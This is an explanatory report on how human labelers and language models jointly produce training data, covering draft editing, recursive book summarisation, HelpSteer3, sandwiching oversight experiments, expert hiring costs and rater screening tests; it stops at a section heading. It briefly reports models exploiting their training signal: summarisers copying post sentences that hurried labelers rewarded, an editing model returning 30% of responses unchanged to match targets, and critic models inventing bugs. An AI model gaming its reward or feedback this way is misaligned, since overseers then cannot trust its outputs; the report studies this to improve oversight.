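# Choosing, instructing and training the people who work with a model to produce its training data

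## How people and models produce training data together

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Its developers then train it further on a far smaller set of examples that show how it should answer. A person and a model produce many of these examples together. The model drafts an answer, offers several, or lists the faults in one, and the person edits, chooses or approves. This report calls the people paid to do this labelers, whatever their expertise, though company papers also call them annotators or contractors. A draft is whatever the model shows a labeler before the labeler decides. The result is a training target, which is an answer, edit, label or rating that developers train a model to reproduce or to score highly. Because both contribute, it is often unclear whether the data reflects the labeler's judgement or the model's.

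When the target is a text to reproduce, developers use supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters to make that text more probable after its prompt. They use ratings and choices less directly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which labelers rank several outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings, and developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model on ranked pairs of outputs.

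Training finds a pattern that fits the labelers' decisions, and the model applies that pattern to every prompt rather than looking up individual decisions. If one labeler deletes the closing disclaimer from two hundred drafts about cooking, the trained model may well drop disclaimers for everyone, including people who ask about medicines, which the labeler never considered.

*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) gives some evidence that judges' preferences can pass to a model even when the training data contains few explicit examples of them. The paper examines which brands models recommend and the public training data of two models, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3. A search of OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs for recommendation requests found the favoured brand named in the better answer 3 times and in the worse answer once. The model therefore had almost nothing explicit to learn its recommendations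 from, though indirect associations elsewhere in the data remain possible. The judges were other models, and a single model, GPT-4o, rated all the answers for Tulu 3, so applying the finding to people is an inference. The closest human equivalent would be a small group of labelers working from one guideline, the written instructions that define a good target.

Some teams deliberately have models copy human decisions. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developers gave model judges the same guideline as their human annotators, but removed the sentences on using language models and, for some judges, those on web search. With each new pair, they also gave the judges up to eight already labelled pairs as examples. A person's verdict on one pair can therefore affect the labels of many pairs that person never saw.

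### Four ways to divide the work

In the simplest arrangement, a person edits the model's draft. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version from the Chinese company StepFun. The labeler reads the model's answer up to the first wrong token (a word or piece of a word). The tool lists the 20 most probable alternatives at that point, and the labeler clicks one or types a replacement. The tool then deletes everything after the correction, the model continues from the corrected text, and the labeler reads on. Across about 132,000 production sessions, the model generated 97.0% of the tokens in the accepted answers, while labelers picked 2.1% from the list and typed 0.9%.

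I would be wrong to take that 0.9% as the person's share of the judgement.

When a labeler replaces one word in a model's draft, the change redirects everything after it. The labeler has also decided that the rest can stand, but that decision is harder to trust, because reading a draft biases people's judgement toward it, an effect known as anchoring.

Yang and colleagues also ran a small comparison with three labelers and 21 image-description prompts. Median time per prompt was 330 seconds with token correction, 336 with ranking four samples and 681 with ordinary editing in a text box. Ordinary editing raised the final text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model that drafted it, by 36%, while token correction changed it by less than 1%. The team considers closeness to the model's wording an advantage for training, but it also means that the labeler's phrasing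 mostly stays out of the data. With so few labelers, the timings are only suggestive, and the three tools differed in interface as well as in method.

Labelers can also choose among samples first and edit afterwards. Meta did this for Llama 3's image-and-text data, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Labelers compared two outputs from a pool of recent models, marked one as chosen on a seven-point scale, and could then correct inaccuracies in it. Editing matters because even the best sample may not be good enough to train on. In the StepFun comparison, ranking four samples yielded a good enough answer for only 11 of the 21 prompts.

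In a lighter variant, people mark the passages they dislike, and the answer is then revised one passage at a time. Each revision forms a preference pair with the version before it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), this method produced 1,303 pairs from 277 annotated responses.

In a third arrangement the model criticises and the person judges. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to point out problems in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that unaided labelers had passed as "flawless". But the critics also invented bugs, which can mislead a person into changing a correct verdict. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many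 bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

The remaining arrangement is for questions too large for one labeler to handle. The model answers the parts, and the person uses those answers to answer the whole question.

### Summarising a book from summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) worked this way at OpenAI to train GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. A labeler needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as a single task in the scheme they adopted instead.

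A fixed algorithm cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. Labelers wrote summaries of passages, and the team fine-tuned the model to imitate them. Labelers then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the team trained a reward model on those choices and used it for reinforcement learning. The work became joint at the next level, where the team joined the model's summaries of 10 to 13 consecutive passages end to end, and labelers wrote and compared summaries of the combined text. The team repeated this procedure on the new summaries until one summary covered the whole book. The summaries used as input usually came from the best model available at the time.

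The guideline's criteria for summaries were coverage, accuracy and coherence. At higher levels, the criteria also included abstraction, meaning larger themes rather than lists of events, and labelers decided how much weight to give it. Labelers were to judge how good each summary was for its length.

Labelers judged each summary only against the text in front of them, not against the whole book, so those at higher levels had to treat errors in lower summaries as true. Wu and colleagues give an example from *Pride and Prejudice*, in which someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only a short passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A labeler one level up would have had to mark a summary that repeated this mistake as accurate. The team would have liked labelers to consult the original when needed, with the model's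 summaries as an aid. They put this off because their models could take in too little text and because it would have complicated the software and the labelers' task.

To test the result, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but its average was well below the average for human summaries. Many read as lists of events. Training on the higher levels was disappointing, and the last large model trained on all levels was worse than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues have no firm explanation and do not rule out a bug. But they found that labelers agreed less with one another when the input summaries were less coherent, so poor summaries at the lower levels seem to have made human judgements at the higher levels less reliable.

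I think the scheme's effect on whose judgement counts is easy to miss.

A labeler near the top decides what matters in the book, but can choose only from what the model has already kept. That labeler may never see a resentment that builds through small details over twenty chapters.

The idea goes back to iterated amplification, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed for tasks that no person can demonstrate or judge alone. A person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the result, so the person has better help in the next round. The only definition of a good answer is implicit in how the person combines the parts, although in the 2018 experiments a hand-coded algorithm stood in for the person.

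### HelpSteer3: one person comments, another edits

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a more recent public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, also divides the human side of the work. Models wrote the responses, and three to five people commented on each. Each comment was 50 to 250 words long and opened with a verdict from a fixed scale, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Different people then edited the response to follow the comments. Two vendors recruited over 7,000 labelers from more than 80 countries, and the labelers were not allowed to use language models themselves.

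The team kept only the three comments whose verdicts agreed most, because early inspection had suggested that outliers tended to be mistaken. An outlier might be one person finding a response slightly helpful when four others found it perfect. Outliers may be mistaken on average, but this filter also removes comments from labelers who noticed something the others missed.

Early in the project, many editors ignored the comments and changed what they thought needed changing. In reply to the prompt "Tourism marriage", for example, the model wrote eight numbered points about destination weddings, and a commenter objected that the point on "unique experiences" was generic. The team accepted an edit that removed only that point. It rejected another that also cut the point on the local economy and added advice about vendor prices and about marrying legally at home before a symbolic ceremony abroad.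 Some readers would prefer the rejected version, but it counted as a bad edit because nobody had asked for the extra changes.

When the researchers inspected samples of these disagreements between editors and commenters, they sided with the commenters much more often. They suspected that editors were reluctant to admit serious faults because they would then have to repair them, whereas commenters lost nothing by raising them. Bad edits shortened the response by 122 characters on average, and good ones lengthened it by about 33. The team had tasks redone and kept both versions, so that a reward model could learn to score the obedient edit above the one that reflected the editor's own opinion.

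The editing model also learned a behavior from the data that no labeler had chosen. After supervised training on the accepted edits, it returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even where the comments described clear faults, which no human editor had done. Wang and colleagues believe the model did this because human edits keep most of the original words, so copying was an easy way to match most of each target. Reinforcement learning removed this behavior.

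### What one round hands to the next

Developers rarely collect data just once. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta gathered over a million comparisons for the model in 14 weekly batches, with improved versions of the model supplying samples along the way. The share of pairs that labelers found nearly equal rose sharply. Meta attributes this to better samples, since two good answers are hard to tell apart. Training on early preferences can also limit later choices. If the first labelers liked bulleted lists, both samples in a later pair will tend to have bullets, so a labeler who prefers plain paragraphs can't express that preference by choosing between them.

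Labelers' critiques can come back to them in the same way. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), labelers who saw a model's critiques found more flaws, including serious ones, as the researchers intended. They also gave lower ratings, and they edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. The model had been trained on data from the same pool of labelers, so its suggestions reflected their own habits of criticism. The suggestions would probably also miss any kind of fault that none of the labelers had looked for.

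In the book project, when Wu and colleagues began a round of reinforcement learning from the model produced by the previous round, the model came to favour summaries that began with "[X] reflects". After that, they started each round from the latest model trained only to imitate human-written summaries, which kept such quirks from accumulating.

NVIDIA's team then ran its trained commenting and editing models on about 22,600 prompts and trained other models on the output. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score on Arena Hard, a test made of difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 88.8. No person wrote or edited those training answers, but the labelers' standards, the filter for agreement and the ruling against independent editors had all shaped the models that wrote and edited them.

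### Measuring whether two labelers agree

Before this repetition starts, a team will want to know whether its labelers apply the same standard. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two people give the same answer. Teams use it to screen candidates and monitor production, but people who give one answer nearly all the time score too high on it.

Suppose two labelers each decide whether 100 drafts are acceptable:

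| | Second labeler: yes | Second labeler: no |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler: yes | 85 | 7 |
| First labeler: no | 7 | 1 |

They agree on 86 drafts, so raw agreement is 86%. But each of them says yes to 92 drafts in 100. Two people who said yes at that rate without reading anything would both say yes on 0.92 × 0.92 of the drafts and both say no on 0.08 × 0.08, which makes 85.3% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was achievable:

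$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.860 - 0.853}{1 - 0.853} \approx 0.05$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so these two agreed barely more than they would have by chance. Of the 15 drafts in the table that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only one.

The labelers in the book project agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model summary was better, a lower raw agreement rate than 86%. If they would have agreed half the time by guessing, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.6. The difference between raw agreement and kappa matters a lot when people work with a model, because a good model's drafts are mostly acceptable, and two labelers who approve nearly everything will look consistent. Even labelers with a high kappa can be wrong, because both may have accepted the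 same mistake in a draft.

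## Choosing between domain experts, trained generalists and crowdworkers

Two labelers who accept the same mistake in a draft often lack the same knowledge, so a team has to consider whom to hire before it measures agreement. It can hire domain experts, such as physicians or lawyers, who have professional training in the subject. It can hire generalist contractors, who have no credentials in the subject but are trained for the project and stay for weeks or months. Or it can use crowdworkers, who pick up short tasks on an open online platform with little training.

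Suppose a model tells someone who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, that it is fine to take ibuprofen with it for a sore back. A crowdworker with three minutes can judge whether the reply is clear and polite, but may well miss the factual error. A generalist with half an hour and a search engine will probably find the warning that the combination can harm the kidneys. A pharmacist already knows this, and will also ask whether the person takes a diuretic, which raises the risk. The reply doesn't mention diuretics, so nothing in it would prompt a layperson to look them up.

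Laypeople do well when the task gives them the evidence they need, as when they compare a summary with the article or check that a recipe uses every ingredient it lists. On such tasks an expert mostly adds cost. Some other judgments have no experts. Fifty ordinary readers are probably better placed than one psychologist to decide which of two condolence messages is kinder, and a crowd platform can supply fifty readers in an afternoon.

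A labeler needs training in the subject when the evidence is spread across many sources, when sources conflict, or when the model has left something out. A single draft can require both a generalist and an expert. If a model summarises a lease, a generalist can check the rent and the dates against the document, while a lawyer may notice that a clause the summary reports accurately has no legal force.

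### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

A model that helps with checking might let a cheaper labeler do an expert's job. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test this, known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts then mark the results.

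In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version at Anthropic, with published answer keys in place of the experts. They used two sets of four-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, which was not long enough to read the story. The labeling company Surge AI recruited five people for each set and paid them at least $20 an hour. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting freely with a 52-billion-parameter model, then another 100 alone.

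| Share of correct answers | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 66% | 50% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, but worse than the experts. The gap with the experts was narrower on QuALITY, where participants could ask the model for a quotation and then look for it in the story. On the exam questions, which came with no text to search, participants asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, or restarted the conversation and asked again to check whether the model's answers were consistent.

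The participants' confidence shows how the missing text affected them. On the exam questions, they were 54% confident on average alone and right 57% of the time. With the model they were 80% confident and right 75% of the time, so their confidence rose more than their accuracy. On the stories, the model's help raised confidence from 38% to 75% and accuracy from 49% to 77%, which narrowed the gap between the two from 11 points to 2.

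Combining votes also helped less on the exam questions when people used the model, adding under 3 points compared with 9 when they worked alone. The most likely reason is that all four had consulted the same model and several had believed the same false statements. Four generalists hired to check one another's work are less independent if they share an assistant.

These figures come from eight people. Bowman and colleagues left out one participant from each group who did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on the exam questions, 89% against 49% on the stories) and beat the model's best result. Leaving them out kept the non-experts below the model, as the design requires. But it matters for hiring that each group of five supposed non-experts included one person who hardly needed the assistant. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which production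 labelers seldom do, and choosing among four options is easier than repairing a draft. The model was weak by present standards. A stronger one makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder for a layperson to spot.

### What web search adds

Web access may not make up for a generalist's lack of training on hard specialist questions. Rein and colleagues tested something close to this with GPQA, a set of 448 four-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer by searching. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, although they could use the web freely and spent over 30 minutes per question on average.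 Guessing would have scored 25%.

Everyday questions aren't written to defeat a search engine, so the gap between experts and non-experts is probably smaller in ordinary production work. GPQA Diamond, the better-known subset of 198 questions, is a poor basis for estimating the gap. Its makers kept only questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong, which guaranteed a gap.

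GPT-4 scored 39% on that subset when GPQA came out, and models have improved greatly since. In 2023, a generalist might have improved a model's draft on organic chemistry with half an hour of searching, but a generalist who overrules a current model after the same amount of searching may well replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Wrong answers from qualified people

Experts make mistakes too, and the way a project selects their work can make those mistakes more common. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions (University of Sydney, 2026). In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, used one of those systems and some independent specialists to audit the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published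 research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half, while the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. One disputed question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, but physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and it may not be a gas.

The exam's developers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. On the health questions, the figure rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag an answer. The error rate an audit finds therefore depends partly on how many experts have to object to an answer.

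Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify it fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The admission rule made this worse because leading models had to fail a question for it to enter the exam, and a model that solves a problem correctly is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong.

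This effect can be strong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and get 50 of the answers wrong. The models solve 70% of the other 950, so those are removed and 285 remain. Nearly all of the 50 bad questions also remain, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. About 15% of the answers in the finished exam are then wrong, compared with 5% of those the experts submitted.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 physics questions from the exam found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, required the solver to assume a maximum number of loading cycles. The official answer assumed ten million, but engineers use one million just as often. A model trained on this answer would learn one specialist's convention as though it were the only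 right one.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. They used that last label when they lacked the expertise to settle a question or when specialists disagreed, so the uncertain questions aren't necessarily wrong. For each repair, two teams of experts worked separately, and another expert chose between their versions or combined them. After the revision, the accuracy of eight models rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. A project that trained on the original answers would have penalised many correct responses.

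### Do experts resist a model's suggestion better?

An expert working with a model also has to notice when it is wrong and hold to a different view. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 people who work in pathology, over half of whom had more than 15 years of experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with a model's estimates on screen. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, participants had to answer within ten seconds for half the images.

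The model helped on average. Without the time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points in the first round to 11.7 in the second. With the limit, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. Participants gave the model's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one (0.44 against 0.55 in a statistical model of their final answers). Poor advice from the model influenced them less, but it still had some effect.

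One common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so each estimate also implies whether the sample is suitable. In 67 of the 560 aided judgements, a participant moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the model. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. The ten-second limit didn't make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. They were off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without the limit.

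Nobody viewed the images a second time without the model, so part of the improvement may come from practice. Some of the harmful switches may also be ordinary variation between two viewings of a difficult image.

Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the model's, with 0 for ignoring it and 1 for adopting it. They grouped participants into four bands by self-reported years of experience. Reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up in band, or about 0.18 lower in the most experienced band than in the least. The time limit raised average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54, about the same as the difference between adjacent bands. Only two participants had under five years' experience and none was a layperson, so the study doesn't directly compare experts with generalists.

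Experts can also rely on a model too little. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the model gives 20% and the true figure is 22%, the pathologist should move most of the way to the model's answer. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which it is generally rational to give independent advice about half the weight, but people tend to give it only about 30%. The most experienced participants may have rejected good advice along with bad. Before paying more for seniority, a team would want to know how often its experts follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong.

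### The market for professional labelers

AI companies now pay a great deal for credentials, despite the doubts about them. The start-up Mercor, worth $10 billion at its latest valuation, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, Katie Bindley reported in the Wall Street Journal (republished by Mint). Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Bindley found top rates of $45 an hour for a project that recruited a video editor, $150 for poets and $250 for dermatologists. A model first interviews applicants. In the same year, Elon Musk's AI company xAI reportedly cut generalist "tutors", as it calls staff who produce training data.

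*You Could Be Next*, a report by The Verge and New York Magazine that 科技迷M (2026) published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, draws on interviews with over 30 people who do this work. It traces demand for this work to the success of training on code. A computer can test whether a program runs, so a model can improve by trial and error, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy. Companies therefore pay professionals to write detailed lists of criteria that a good answer must meet. On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria, and each task took hours. An expert who writes criteria has more influence than one who corrects a single draft, because a developer can use the same list to score thousands of answers.

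Some projects want only requests that the model fails, which recreates a problem from Humanity's Last Exam. An accountant who has spent all afternoon looking for a question the model can't answer may settle on one that the model answered correctly and the accountant got wrong.

The same workers described requirements that rose as time and pay fell. One, under the name Katya, joined a project almost identical to an earlier one, but she now also had to make the model fail, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. The time allowed for each of a retail specialist's tasks fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She began asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompts so that the model would fail on them, although the data companies forbid it. As a result, some of the judgement the client was paying her for came from chatbots.

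A television writer stopped his timer while he read instructions and finished overdue tasks without pay, so his recorded time was shorter than the time he worked. Managers who use such records to set the next time limit will make it too short, and the pathology results suggest that experts rely more on the model when they are hurried.

Expertise costs much less in some countries. Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (*Eye of Judgement*, 2025) paid specialists $10.73 an hour for a set of Russian-language test prompts. A prompt took two hours on average, or two and a half if it was long, so each cost roughly $21 to $27 in wages. Reviewers sent back 16% of the prompts because they didn't fit the intended task or level of difficulty.

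The team also had experts score answers from people and models on a scale from 0 to 2. Human-written answers averaged 1.70 on problem-solving tasks, compared with 1.18 for the best model, but 1.39 on recommendations, compared with 1.65 for the best models. Since 2024 models were already ahead on some tasks, paying people to write those answers from scratch could yield worse text than a model produces for almost nothing. On those tasks, people's time is better spent choosing or correcting drafts.

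### Comparing teams on a fixed budget

A team with $12,000 wants corrected answers to specialist questions. The figures that follow are invented, but the pay rates are within the range of those above.

A generalist earns $20 an hour, spends 30 minutes on each draft and leaves 20% of the targets wrong. An expert earns $100 an hour, takes 24 minutes and leaves 5% wrong. In a mixed team, a generalist corrects the draft and an expert then reviews it for six minutes, fixing 60% of the remaining errors, which lowers the error rate to 8%.

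| | Generalists | Mixed team | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per target | $10 | $20 | $40 |
| Targets for $12,000 | 1,200 | 600 | 300 |
| Correct targets | 960 | 552 | 285 |
| Wrong targets | 240 | 48 | 15 |
| Correct targets per $100 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

Generalists produce the most correct targets per dollar by a wide margin. But the model also trains on the wrong ones, and the team can't tell which they are. Let each wrong target cancel the benefit of *w* correct ones:

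$$\text{net value} = \text{correct targets} - w \times \text{wrong targets}$$

If *w* is 4, the generalists' 240 errors cancel out all their good work (960 − 960 = 0), while the experts' total is 225 and the mixed team's is 360. With these figures, generalists are the best choice when *w* is below about 2.1, the mixed team when it is between 2.1 and 8.1, and experts when it is higher. A team can judge whether *w* is nearer 1, as it might be for film recommendations, or nearer 20, as it might be for drug doses, even though nobody can measure it precisely.

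The mixed team produces more correct targets per dollar than experts alone only if a review takes less than about 17 minutes. Some answers, such as long derivations, can be checked only by working through the whole problem again. The expert then spends the full 24 minutes, each target costs $50, and it would be better to use experts alone.

Whether the mixed team wins also depends on the reviewer's alertness. An expert who sees a polished answer that a colleague has already approved may find only 30% of the errors instead of 60%. In that case, the mixed team wins only if *w* is between about 2.8 and 3.3.

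A cheaper plan is to send the expert only the answers that the generalists feel unsure about. Results on the exam questions in Bowman and colleagues' experiment suggest that this would miss most of the errors. When four assisted participants combined their votes, they reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 questions, and 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of their 22 mistakes were therefore among the answers they were most confident in. An expert who reviewed only the other 16 questions would have found about six mistakes.

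## Testing candidates by their agreement with the researchers

Teams usually choose among applicants for labeling jobs with an entrance test. The researchers complete a set of tasks, candidates complete the same ones, and those who agree with the researchers often enough get the job. The best documented test is the one OpenAI used in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It is old by the standards of the field, but few developers have described theirs as fully since.

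### The InstructGPT test

*Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. Earlier projects had mostly dealt with summaries, but these contractors would see whatever users typed, some of it political, sexual or violent. Much of the screening therefore dealt with sensitive material.

Candidates flagged sensitive content in prompts and answers that the researchers had already labeled. They also ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared those rankings with their own. Next, candidates wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the answers from 1 to 7. Finally, the researchers asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. OpenAI included this question because it wanted a team that could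 recognise offensive content about many different groups but could not legally hire people by demographic group.

The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for writing. They made the final choice subjectively from anonymised results, partly because nobody can mark a candidate's description of their own competence. Candidates did not have to correct a model's draft in any of the exercises.

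It is unclear how much the test achieved. For comparison, OpenAI hired more contractors from the same vendors without screening them. These contractors agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labelers. Both groups had similar preferences among the models. The two groups may not have judged the same items, so the gap doesn't show that screening did harm, but these figures give no evidence that it made labelers more consistent.

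### Why researchers began to measure agreement

The idea of comparing labelers with researchers came from an earlier disappointment at OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, paid labelers through Scale AI to pick the best of four texts. In one task the texts continued a story cheerfully, and in another they summarised Reddit posts. Afterwards two of the researchers answered 100 of the same questions for each task. They agreed with each other 62% of the time on the stories and 61% on the summaries, but with the labelers only 44% and 38%. Guessing would have given 25%. (The main text of the paper puts agreement between researchers and labelers at 38% and 46%, but the more detailed appendix gives those figures for agreement between pairs of labelers.)

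The models learned to copy whole sentences from the posts, and labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences.

For its next project, OpenAI hired its own labelers and stayed in close contact with them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports that these labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. They chose between two texts instead of four, which makes agreement by chance more likely, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one for summaries, which was about half as high. The bottom two rows of this table correct for chance as Cohen's kappa does, assuming that guesses would be spread evenly over the options.

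| | Best of four summaries (2019) | Better of two summaries (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Two researchers | 61% | 73% |
| Researcher and labeler | 38% | 77% |
| Two researchers, corrected | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Researcher and labeler, corrected | 0.17 | 0.54 |

The researchers agreed with each other about as much as before, so nearly all the improvement came from the labelers. The 77% comes from one kind of comparison, for which the team had the most data from researchers. The estimate for the whole training set was 73%.

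Higher agreement with researchers doesn't guarantee better training data. Stiennon and colleagues dismissed their weakest labelers during the project, but their reward model did not improve when they left out data from people with low agreement. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers agreed poorly with crowdworkers on average, and agreement was an unreliable guide to the overall quality of the conversations, according to *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

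### Super raters

Some teams use the test to build a small permanent group of raters. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes how DeepMind did this for GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations. The researchers rated 20 pairs of answers, as did 100 crowdworkers. Candidates had to match the researchers at least 85% of the time on whether an answer was plausible, whether the quotation supported it and which answer was better. Only 24 passed. After three more rounds, DeepMind had 113 "super raters", who supplied all the training data. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes the general practice of giving labelers with high agreement priority for later work.

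DeepMind also gave people a simpler check before each new experiment. It had four easy examples, and about 85% of people passed by getting at least three right. Most of those who failed the agreement test therefore probably understood the task, but lost their place because they judged harder cases differently from the researchers or had bad luck on a short test.

If the same group also evaluates the finished model, the model may score well because it has learned that group's habits. Ziegler and colleagues had already called this kind of evaluation "perilous". DeepMind brought in new people for two of its evaluations and excluded super raters.

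### What developers have published since

*Decoding Alignment*, which surveys what developers disclose about their data, found no further information on labeler selection for GPT-4 and the work that followed it. Meta disclosed more in *Llama 2*. Its four-part test required writing samples, 80% agreement on a set of 42 questions, and more than 26 out of 31 answers on another set that matched those Meta had collected from several members of its team.

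Most of the other detailed accounts come from research datasets. *MENLO* (2025), a project on how natural models sound in 47 languages, set a pass mark of 80% on items the researchers had answered, and retrained people who scored lower. The practice tests used English examples, so they could test whether candidates understood the criteria but not how well they judged Swahili or Thai. The recruitment test for *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish models, had candidates correct flawed model outputs and write better answers where the model's were inadequate. This is closer to working jointly with a model than ranking is, although candidates corrected grammar, spelling, syntax and style rather than facts.

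Some teams test understanding instead of agreement, but people can understand the instructions and still prefer different answers. DeepMind required raters for its dialogue model Sparrow to pass at least 75% of the comprehension checks. Those who passed still agreed only 67% of the time on which of three responses was best, according to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022).

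### Luck in a short test

Suppose a test has 40 items and a pass mark of 75%, so a candidate needs 30 matches. Someone who would agree with the researchers on a proportion *p* of all possible items passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=30}^{40} \binom{40}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{40-k}$$

A candidate whose true agreement is 70% should fail this test but will pass 31% of the time, and one whose true agreement is 80% should pass but will fail 16% of the time. The next table repeats the calculation for tests of other lengths. Its first three rows use the pass marks from GopherCite's preference ratings, an OpenAI mathematics project described below, and Llama 2's set of 31 questions.

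| Items | Matches needed | Passes with true agreement of 70% | Passes with true agreement of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 11% | 41% |
| 30 | 23 | 28% | 76% |
| 31 | 27 | 2% | 23% |
| 40 | 30 | 31% | 84% |
| 200 | 150 | 7% | 97% |

Raising the pass mark on a short test keeps out weak candidates but also rejects most good ones. Only a longer test separates the two groups well.

The damage depends on who applies. If 90 candidates have a true agreement of 70% and 10 have 80%, the 40-item test admits about 28 of the weaker group and 8 of the stronger, so over three quarters of the new team falls below the standard. A 200-item test admits about 6 weaker candidates and 10 stronger ones. A platform that attracts thousands of applicants for a few places has much the same problem.

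A 200-item test takes hours that candidates should be paid for, and the researchers have to answer every item too. It's cheaper to begin with a short, lenient test and give a longer one only to those who pass. If the team requires only 28 matches out of 40, a candidate whose true rate of agreement with the researchers is 80% has a 96% chance of passing, and 42% of those whose true rate is 70% are eliminated. The team can also hide test items among the real work to keep testing people after it hires them.

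OpenAI screened labelers this way when it collected a large set of labels on mathematical reasoning, according to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Labelers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 questions before they started. In each of the ten rounds of production that followed, researchers hid 10 to 20 more test questions among the tasks and removed labelers whose quality had fallen too far.

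### When the researchers disagree

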